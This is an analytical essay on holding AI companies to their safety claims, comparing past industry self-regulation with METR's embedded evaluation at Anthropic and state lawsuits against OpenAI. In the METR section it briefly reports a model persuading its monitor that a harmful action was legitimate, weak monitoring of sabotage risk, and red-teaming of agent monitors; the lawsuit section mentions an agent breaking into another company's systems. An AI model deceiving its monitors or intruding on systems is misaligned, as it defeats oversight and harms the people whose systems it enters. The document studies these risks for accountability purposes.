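Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, had leverage over companies because they wanted his approval. In 1971 he became the first Black director of General Motors, which had factories in apartheid South Africa. In 1977 he published a short code for American companies operating there. It required them to desegregate their workplaces, give equal pay for equal work, train Black workers and promote them into management, and improve life in their communities. Twelve companies signed at first, and the number later passed a hundred. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded the signatories every year.

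Sullivan's closeness to the companies gave him influence over them, but it also helped them deflect criticism. Signatories desegregated canteens and paid for schools and housing, and Sullivan tightened the code over time, eventually requiring them to oppose the apartheid laws themselves. But companies and universities used his name to resist demands to pull out of South Africa altogether. A university could tell its students that it held shares only in companies with good Sullivan grades. American companies employed only about 1% of Black South African workers, so even perfect compliance would not have ended apartheid.

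In May 1985 Sullivan said he would tell the companies to leave South Africa if it had not abolished apartheid within two years. It had not, so on 3 June 1987 he withdrew his support for the code, called on every American company to leave within nine months, and asked the American government to end trade with South Africa. Announcing the condition so far ahead made it hard for him to back down or for anyone to say he had acted in anger.

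Sullivan's withdrawal did not make the companies leave. Many had already gone, including General Motors and IBM, which announced their departures in 1986 under pressure from shareholders, city governments and falling profits. Congress had also passed sanctions that year, over President Reagan's veto. Most of the companies that stayed continued the programme under another name, and even those that left often sold their factories to local managers and kept supplying parts. But after June 1987, no company could use the support of the code's author as an excuse for staying.

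An adviser or outside reviewer who lends their reputation to an AI company could do what Sullivan did in 1985 and say in advance what would make them resign and by when. This requires no sacrifice at the time, and if they then stayed silent, people would know that the condition had not been met. Coxon's resignation had more force than an anonymous complaint, but he could resign only once, and nobody outside Anthropic knew beforehand what would make him do it.

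### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Sullivan's position depended partly on people who thought his code was a sham. While students and unions were demanding complete withdrawal, a company had reason to sign something milder. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. Radicals may make moderates look reasonable and worth dealing with, or they may discredit everyone who shares the cause.

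Herbert Haines (1984) found a positive effect in the American civil rights movement. He tracked the outside income of seven organisations between 1957 and 1970. Donations to the moderate ones rose sharply as Black activism became more militant, which suggests that white donors and foundations were funding the groups they found less alarming. In Gamson's terms, though, Haines measured acceptance, and more money for moderate groups does not show that the people they spoke for gained more. The money could even speed up co-optation if donors prefer the groups to stay moderate.

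Later experiments suggest how the effect works. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) described animal rights and climate groups to 2,772 people and varied whether a more radical group existed beside a moderate one. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates looked less extreme by comparison. Radical goals alone did not have this effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory. After the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London, people who had become more aware of the group felt closer to Friends of the Earth, a much milder organisation.

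Omar Wasow (2020) found that nonviolent Black protests in the 1960s moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans and probably tipped the 1968 presidential election. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared campaigns against governments around the world and found that having an armed wing did not generally help a nonviolent movement and tended to reduce participation in it.

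AI safety's radicals mostly combine radical goals with ordinary tactics. They seek a ban on self-improving AI through petitions, lawsuits and peaceful protests. Simpson and colleagues' evidence suggests that this combination should do little to make moderate groups more popular with the public. Protests may still help moderates negotiate, because they give executives a reason to make concessions to groups that ask for less. This only works if the moderates actually ask for something and are free to join the protesters if the company refuses.

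## What outside inspection can and cannot secure

Campaigners can tell from outside whether a company has published a promised report, but someone has to inspect the company to tell whether the report is accurate. The obvious choice is a third-party verifier, which is independent of both the company and its industry association. However, two American industries set up their own safety programmes after disasters, and the more successful programme relied on inspectors employed by the industry itself.

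### Responsible Care, a pledge without inspectors

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Four years later, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, found that they appear in industries the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The association required every member to sign up, but for more than a decade members mostly reported their own progress, and the association did not expel those that made little.

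King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the pledge made plants cleaner. They followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies in the programme started out dirtier than average and improved more slowly than companies outside it.

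Dirty companies might have joined because they had the most to gain from the badge, as with the privacy seals that attracted untrustworthy websites. They might also have improved slowly because their plants were harder to clean up, not because of the programme. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to separate these explanations using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It uses instrumental variables, factors that make a firm more likely to join but should not otherwise affect how much its plants pollute. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

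The same researchers got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two-thirds. A plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and brings inspectors, while neighbours suffer most of the harm from a slow leak. A voluntary code may help companies do what is already in their interest. If so, an AI company's pledges should work better against failures that embarrass it in front of customers than against dangers that mostly affect other people.

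### What certification added

Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the trade association's spokesman responding to this research. He said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. In 2005, the association required all participants to obtain independent certification. King later wrote that the research had helped to reform the programme, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. King also listed common features of effective programmes, including impartial compliance checks and some outside threat, from campaigners or government, to discipline members.

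Under the new rules, an auditor visits a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants to check that the management system is in place. This makes it harder to sign the pledge and do nothing. But a company can follow every procedure in its manual, be correctly certified, and still pollute as much as before. The pollution studies above stop in 2001, so they can't show whether the auditors helped. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) made a similar complaint about the wider debate on voluntary programmes.

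Companies also choose and pay their own certifiers, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this can make audits less reliable. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. The regulator could also close factories, so a bad reading could have consequences.

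### The nuclear industry inspects itself

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Their dues fund it, so it does not count as a third party.

About every two years, a team of around twenty people from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), including engineers on loan from other operators, spends two weeks at a plant. They watch the control room at work, question staff and read maintenance records, then rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The chief executive hears the rating in person. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, describes an annual meeting where chief executives learned how their plants compared with everyone else's. The industry's mutual insurer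 also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

The operators had unusual reasons to accept this. Another meltdown anywhere could have closed all their plants, and federal law requires each of them to help pay for a serious accident at any American reactor. The limit on that contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. Most operators were also regional monopolies at the time, so one could lend its best engineers to another without losing customers. By contrast, the members of Responsible Care shared little besides a reputation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats free riding as one of the main problems in such programmes, because the whole industry is harmed when one member fails.

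Pressure from other nuclear companies was not always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter blaming senior managers at the company that ran the plant, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Rees argues that INPO's influence depended on the regulator behind it.

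Reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it usually had none. INPO was not solely responsible, since the regulator also tightened its rules. Neither body prevented a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid ate through the steel lid of the reactor vessel over several years. When workers discovered the hole in March 2002, only a thin inner lining still held back the pressure. INPO's teams and the government's resident inspectors had both been in the plant during those years but missed what the evidence meant, so more access would not have solved the problem.

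INPO also keeps its findings secret. The campaign group Critical Mass sued for reports that INPO had given the regulator in confidence, and lost in 1992. The case for secrecy is that engineers admit more when their mistakes won't end up in a newspaper. But the public then has to trust the regulator and the insurer to act on reports it never sees. The AI industry has no equivalent regulator or insurer, so its inspectors need the freedom to publish much more than INPO does.

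The table compares both programmes with the arrangement that Anthropic made with METR in October 2026.

| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Members, for their own reporting | All operators, through dues | METR takes no payment from Anthropic |
| **What inspectors see** | Mostly what companies tell them | The whole plant, for two weeks every two years | Nearly everything that Anthropic's own risk team sees |
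| **Who may publish** | Each company | Nobody outside the industry sees ratings, apart from the regulator | METR, after redactions that Anthropic can insist on |
| **What a bad result costs** | Very little | Standing among peers, higher premiums and trouble with a regulator that can close the plant | Bad publicity |

### METR moves into Anthropic's offices

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Amodei had promised something similar in September, and Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would instead see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

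春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report, describes the access Anthropic gives six METR employees. They have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the internal design of its models, which it considers a serious leak risk and rarely relevant to safety. The six work under binding contracts and may not share what they learn with the rest of METR.

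Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require the removal of information in narrow categories fixed in advance, and it has the final say on what belongs in them. METR may then tell the public that Anthropic removed something and whether the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the content, according to a company statement that Сизов quotes. This right to complain is the main protection against abuse of the categories, because readers would at least know that something was missing and that someone who had seen it objected to its removal.

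METR's terms are the most generous of the three levels Anthropic offers. At the most restricted level, Anthropic chooses what an evaluator sees, and the evaluator needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything. Other evaluators, including SecureBio, which studies biological threats, have so far had narrower terms than METR. When SecureBio reviewed part of an earlier Risk Report, Anthropic gave it the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material and answered more than 70 follow-up questions, but kept the right to block the review.

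Anthropic thinks a pooled fund or government should eventually pay evaluators, which is close to the lesson from Gujarat. Neither source of funding exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work, while METR relies on its own donors. Donors pledged METR about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, so METR can afford to do without Anthropic's money.

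### What METR found

METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's work in May, under tighter terms, when it examined the February Risk Report's argument that there was very little danger of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small, vaguely worded survey of its own staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it.

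In September, METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview and ten working days of access to the model. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and that METR then approved the final text. Readers could not tell from the summary which words were Anthropic's.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low as of mid-July. The reviewers agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably reveal a higher risk if there were one. For instance,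 Anthropic had used a test of how well models conceal things to estimate whether they could evade its monitoring. The test did not cover whether a model could persuade the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which had since happened in a real incident.

The private version of the Risk Report described past cases of worrying behaviour and how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker, and some risks of sabotage to safety research higher, than a reader of the public version would suppose. They urged Anthropic to publish four of the pieces it had removed. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, because the reviewers had started before the new terms, but it did neither, which counts in its favour because the review's judgment was damaging.

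METR's largest inspection ended nine days later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. The staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

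The public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is consistent with a wide range of estimates. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR relied on further evidence to settle on its estimate, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

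*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who runs its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason for them is good if you fear a race, since an account of how Anthropic got faster would help any laboratory that wanted to catch up. But a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything about its research. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't tell whether it supports 1.3 or 3.

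Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, which METR began in August. In October, Anthropic announced narrower categories of information it could redact. Those new terms will be tested when METR wants to publish evidence like what was redacted here and Anthropic can justify redacting it only under the listed categories.

Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, which would have been one of the most direct tests of its public image. METR disclosed this, and also that a team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

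### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Alongside the assessment, METR reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in August about the speed of its research. Anthropic stated in the public Risk Report that AI was making that research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The policy's threshold for AI research was a doubling of progress. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

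METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording accurately reported its central estimate, but readers would have taken it to mean that the company was comfortably below its threshold, when the company was unsure which side it was on. Readers could not have discovered this from the public document alone.

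Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The review may have prompted the announcement, but Anthropic had read the findings earlier to redact them, and its own staff may have been reaching the same view. Anyone who compared the August wording with the review could see that the announcement was less sudden than it looked.

METR has agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on catastrophic risk each time, while criticising the reasoning. An evaluator might do this because it is anxious to keep its access, or because the models really are too weak to cause a catastrophe. The second reason will disappear as the models improve, and METR may then have to say that a risk is too high while its staff are still working in Anthropic's offices.

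### OpenAI, Google and the government testers

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies decided which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no control over the rest of the text, according to a summary from METR (2026). METR reported that no redactions mattered to its conclusions beyond those it identified. This served readers better than the November assessment, probably because the questions were less commercially sensitive.

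METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and published the results in March. In October, METR and the safety group Redwood Research reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this. The two exercises are a useful check on favouritism because METR did similar work at rival companies and reported weaknesses at both.

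When Amodei proposed putting evaluators inside companies, Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same. Until companies publish their terms, "embedded evaluator" could mean anything from METR's six desks to an escorted visit. METR does not list xAI among its partners in risk assessments.

Government testers don't depend on companies for money, and they can see secrets that a non-profit can't, such as intelligence about weapons. But they may still need a company to give them access to its models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute, which led to fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. The American government had not published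 its framework for AI security, and groups on the left and right jointly asked for its release. A secret government test can protect people if officials act on the result, but it does little to help customers or campaigners find out whether a company's safety claims are true.

### Grading companies from their documents

Most outsiders have to rely on public documents, and scorecards save them from reading every one. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute. The institute's staff collect evidence from company publications, news reports and a voluntary company questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got C+ overall and Google DeepMind got C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got D, and Alibaba got D−. No company scored above D for existential safety,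 which covers companies' plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people.

The institute wants AI development to slow down and has since condemned Anthropic for racing ahead, so favouritism does not explain its high grade for the company. Its low grades are more open to suspicion, but it publishes the indicators, so anyone can dispute them. The overall grade, like an averaged safety score, hides differences between areas. A customer worried about chatbots and children and a researcher worried about loss of control both see Anthropic's C+, although the company got a D in the area that most concerns the researcher.

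Grades also go out of date. Two months after this edition, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. A panel that works from documents also can't detect the problem METR found in the August Risk Report, because a sentence such as "not yet by a factor of 2" looks unusually candid to someone who hasn't seen the private estimate. Scorecards are good at exposing companies that publish nothing but much worse at distinguishing between two that publish a lot, which is the comparison a company selling itself as the safe choice most wants people to make.

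### When inspection changes behaviour

Before the public learns of a fault that a company is hiding, an inspector has to come across it, recognise it as a fault and be free to describe it. The table shows an invented probability for each step and the product of all three.

| Type of inspection | Comes across it | Recognises it | May describe it | Public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a released model from outside | 20% | 60% | 100% | 12% |
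| Working inside, with heavy redaction | 80% | 60% | 50% | 24% |
| Working inside, with light redaction | 80% | 60% | 90% | 43% |

In the earlier example, a company gains 95 from a lie and loses 500 if caught, so it no longer gains by lying once the chance of detection reaches 19%. With these numbers, an inspector inside the company deters the lie even with heavy redaction, but one testing from outside does not. If the company loses only 150 when caught, its expected loss under the best inspection is about 65, which is still less than the 95 it gains. Inspection and penalties were both weak under Responsible Care and both strong under INPO. METR's access to Anthropic has so far strengthened only inspection.

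Inspection may be more valuable when a company sincerely believes its own claim, because it then has every reason to listen to someone who finds its mistake. METR's criticism of the concealment test is an example, since nothing suggests that Anthropic chose a bad test on purpose. In such cases the second step, recognising the fault, matters most, and it depends on how well anyone understands the danger. Two sets of inspectors missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, even though corrosion was a long-familiar problem.

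Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra, who works at METR but gives personal views in the essay, would rather companies published the evidence so that many people could argue about what it means. A policy chief at Hugging Face, which is discussing an evaluator role with Anthropic, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Even with excellent access, six people can all make the same mistake, and redaction prevents anyone else from noticing it.

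Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges objects that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The first objection is serious, but METR's published criticism is better evidence of whether it is independent than the shared building is. The second is plainly right if six people are supposed to supervise a company of Anthropic's size, but less clearly right if they only investigate a few questions in depth.

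Gyges's third objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom governments place inside the largest banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR can only publish its findings, so if it announced that a model was too dangerous to release, Anthropic could release the model anyway and decline to renew the arrangement. METR can also object to redactions but can't overrule them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the redactions were worth accepting to get the November assessment at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

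## How law can hold companies to their safety claims

Courts and regulators can fine Anthropic or order it to correct an advertisement. METR can publish a damaging finding about the company, but it has neither of these powers. Consumer law covers what a company tells its customers, securities law covers what it tells investors, and a few new statutes require it to follow its published safety framework.

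| American law | Who can usually sue | What they must prove | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumer law** | State attorneys general, the FTC and sometimes customers | A statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that mattered | Orders to stop, penalties, sometimes refunds |
| **Securities law** | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | A statement misled investors about something important; in most private suits, also that the company knew or was reckless, and that investors lost money as a result | Fines, and compensation for investors' losses |
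| **Transparency statutes** | A state attorney general | The company published no framework, broke its own, or made a seriously misleading statement about it | Fines |

A company could comply with all of these laws and still sell a dangerous model, as long as it described the model accurately and followed its own rules. Other laws, such as those on negligence and defective products, deal with the danger itself.

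American courts also tend to dismiss vague boasts as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable person relies on. "We care deeply about safety" is hard to challenge in court, while "an outside laboratory tested this model for weapons risks before release" can be shown to be true or false. Companies therefore face the most legal risk when they make the specific claims that are most useful to customers, so a cautious company lawyer will prefer vague ones.

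### Environmental claims as a model

Regulators have dealt with this problem for decades in environmental advertising. In its Green Guides, first issued in 1992 and revised in 2012, the FTC explains to companies how it interprets words such as "recyclable" and "eco-friendly". The guides aren't binding, so the FTC still has to prove deception in each case, although some states have written parts of them into law. Their most useful advice is to avoid broad, unqualified claims, because few companies could prove all the benefits that consumers read into them. In an FTC survey, roughly half of consumers took words like "green" to imply specific benefits that the advertiser had never mentioned.

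American advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. This rule already applies to AI. In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well they detected weapons. At one school, a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. It paid no fine, because the FTC usually can't impose one for a first offence of this kind.

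The European Union has gone further and banned some vague claims outright. Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, adds several environmental claims to the EU's list of practices that are always unfair. The directive covers AI companies' environmental claims but not their claims about dangerous models, so the right-hand column below only illustrates what similar rules for AI might ban.

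| What the directive restricts | A possible equivalent for AI safety |
|---|---|
| A general claim such as "eco-friendly" without recognised excellent performance to support it | "The responsible choice in AI", with no test or result to support it |
| A claim about a whole product that is true of only one part | "Our safest model yet", when the model has only become more polite |
| A sustainability label with no independent certification or public authority behind it | A safety badge that a company designs and awards to itself |
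| Presenting something the law requires as a special feature | Advertising a safety framework that every large developer has to publish |
| A promise about future performance without a public, realistic plan, measurable dated targets and regular independent checks | "We will slow down if necessary", with no trigger, date or outside reviewer |

Authorities must judge claims about the future case by case, while the other four practices are banned automatically. National consumer authorities and courts enforce the directive, and in many countries competitors and consumer groups can also sue. When authorities in several countries pursue a serious violation together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries. A second EU proposal would have required companies to get environmental claims verified before using them, but negotiations stalled in June 2025.

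The rule on future promises would be the most valuable to copy. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap already has dated goals, but Anthropic grades its own progress towards them.

### Better conduct or silence

A company that can't support a claim can improve its product or drop the claim, and dropping it is usually cheaper. In 2022 the Dutch consumer authority told the clothing retailers H&M and Decathlon that labels such as "Conscious" and "Ecodesign" were too vague. The companies agreed to adjust or remove the labels and together gave €900,000 to sustainable causes. Shoppers saw fewer misleading labels, but the settlement did not require the companies to change how they made their clothes.

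When Canada's Parliament tightened the law on environmental claims in June 2024, Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, removed almost everything from its website and social media. It said the new law was too uncertain. In November 2025 the government proposed to drop part of the law, partly because companies had stopped talking about their environmental work.

Silence can be an improvement if the claims were false. But in 2022 South Pole, which sells climate services, surveyed about 1,200 large companies with climate targets and found that nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise them. South Pole has an interest in getting companies to talk about climate, and the survey can't show how many of the quiet ones feared lawsuits. Still, the finding fits Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that pressure can make good performers go quiet.

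Rules that require disclosure have a better record of changing conduct, because companies can't avoid them by saying nothing. In 2013 Britain began requiring companies listed on its main stock market to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Benedikt Downar and colleagues (2021) found that these companies cut their emissions by about 8% more than similar companies elsewhere in Europe. An AI law would probably do more good by requiring every large developer to publish the same test results than by punishing the developers that choose to advertise theirs.

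### The suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued Sam Altman personally, which Florida law allows if an officer directed or knowingly permitted deception, according to theinnovationattorney, in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of deceiving customers in several ways:

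- saying that ChatGPT was safe, and that safety was central to OpenAI's mission, while knowing that the chatbot often gave false or dangerous information
- saying that ChatGPT went through adequate safety testing while undermining safety for profit
- advertising it for complex tasks, such as running a 2,000-acre farm, without mentioning that it makes mistakes
- making it sound human through first-person pronouns and emotional language
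- failing to warn people of its dangers, especially to children

A court could most easily check the claim about testing, since OpenAI's records should show what it tested and whether managers cut the work short. The statement about OpenAI's mission is much closer to puffery. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" falls in between, because a customer might believe it but could quickly discover that it was exaggerated. OpenAI can also point out that ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes. Florida would presumably reply that a small notice on the screen does not correct an advertising campaign.

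Florida wants damages, repayment of profits and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive, so Florida need not prove that anyone lied on purpose. The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. OpenAI's maximum penalty would be $1 million if the court counted a hundred misleading advertisements, but $10 billion if it counted a million misled users.

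Florida also wants to stop OpenAI from describing ChatGPT as safe, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the suit. EPIC says no law has an exemption for AI. The Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no immediate comment on the day Florida sued.

Florida and OpenAI spent the summer disputing whether a state or federal court should hear Florida's lawsuit. Breckenridge (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, reported that the case was before a federal judge in July and that Florida wanted it returned to state court. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported in September that the judge had sent it back.

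Two weeks later, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would, before any trial, bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. In its motion, the state cites OpenAI's own calls for regulation and argues that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". This request goes well beyond ordinary consumer law. If OpenAI misled customers, the natural remedy is to correct the statements and compensate them, and it isn't obvious why the same law should govern which models OpenAI may build.

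On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. They accuse the company of misleading people about its safety testing and blame it for AI agents that hacked into other companies' systems. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and that some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

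OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, the company also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users used ChatGPT for learning, information or productive work, and that teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on it on average. It said it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". On the hacking claims, OpenAI said it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident in which an agent broke into another AI company's systems.

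The Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states' allegations may all predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. This could weaken the case for new restrictions but would not excuse earlier false statements. The states doubt that the current version is safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media has said some of the new protections don't work as intended.

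Neely (2026) argued in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that the states were attacking what OpenAI said about its model, not the danger of the model itself. This describes the deception claims well, but Florida also accuses OpenAI of negligence and of selling a defective product, and it could win on those claims even if every advertisement was accurate. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI deceived anyone. The states may settle, as nearly all of them did with Meta in August 2026, when Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. A similar settlement could change ChatGPT without establishing what a company may say about AI safety.

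### When warnings become evidence

Florida objects to OpenAI's reassurances, but a suit that four nonprofits filed on 12 November 2026 relies on AI companies' warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. It quotes Altman saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Amodei putting the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The nonprofits accept the warnings, writing that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," and conclude that a court must stop the companies.

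California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs sue over business practices that break other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits allege five unlawful practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

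Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Proving that developing a model is unlawful will be harder. A chief executive's estimate that AI might go badly shows that the company knew of a danger, but not that it broke a particular law. The reported break-ins are stronger evidence because they have already happened. By 13 November, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled.

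Together, these suits give companies a reason to say as little as possible. A lawyer who had read both complaints might advise a chief executive not to call a model either safe or dangerous. Florida has to show that OpenAI's reassurances misled people, so an accurate, specific claim would be a good defence. But if judges accept the nonprofits' use of an honest warning, the company that gave it would have no similar protection. People who want companies to admit danger should worry about the nonprofits' suit even if they share its goal, and should support laws that require such admissions from every company.

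### What Anthropic told investors

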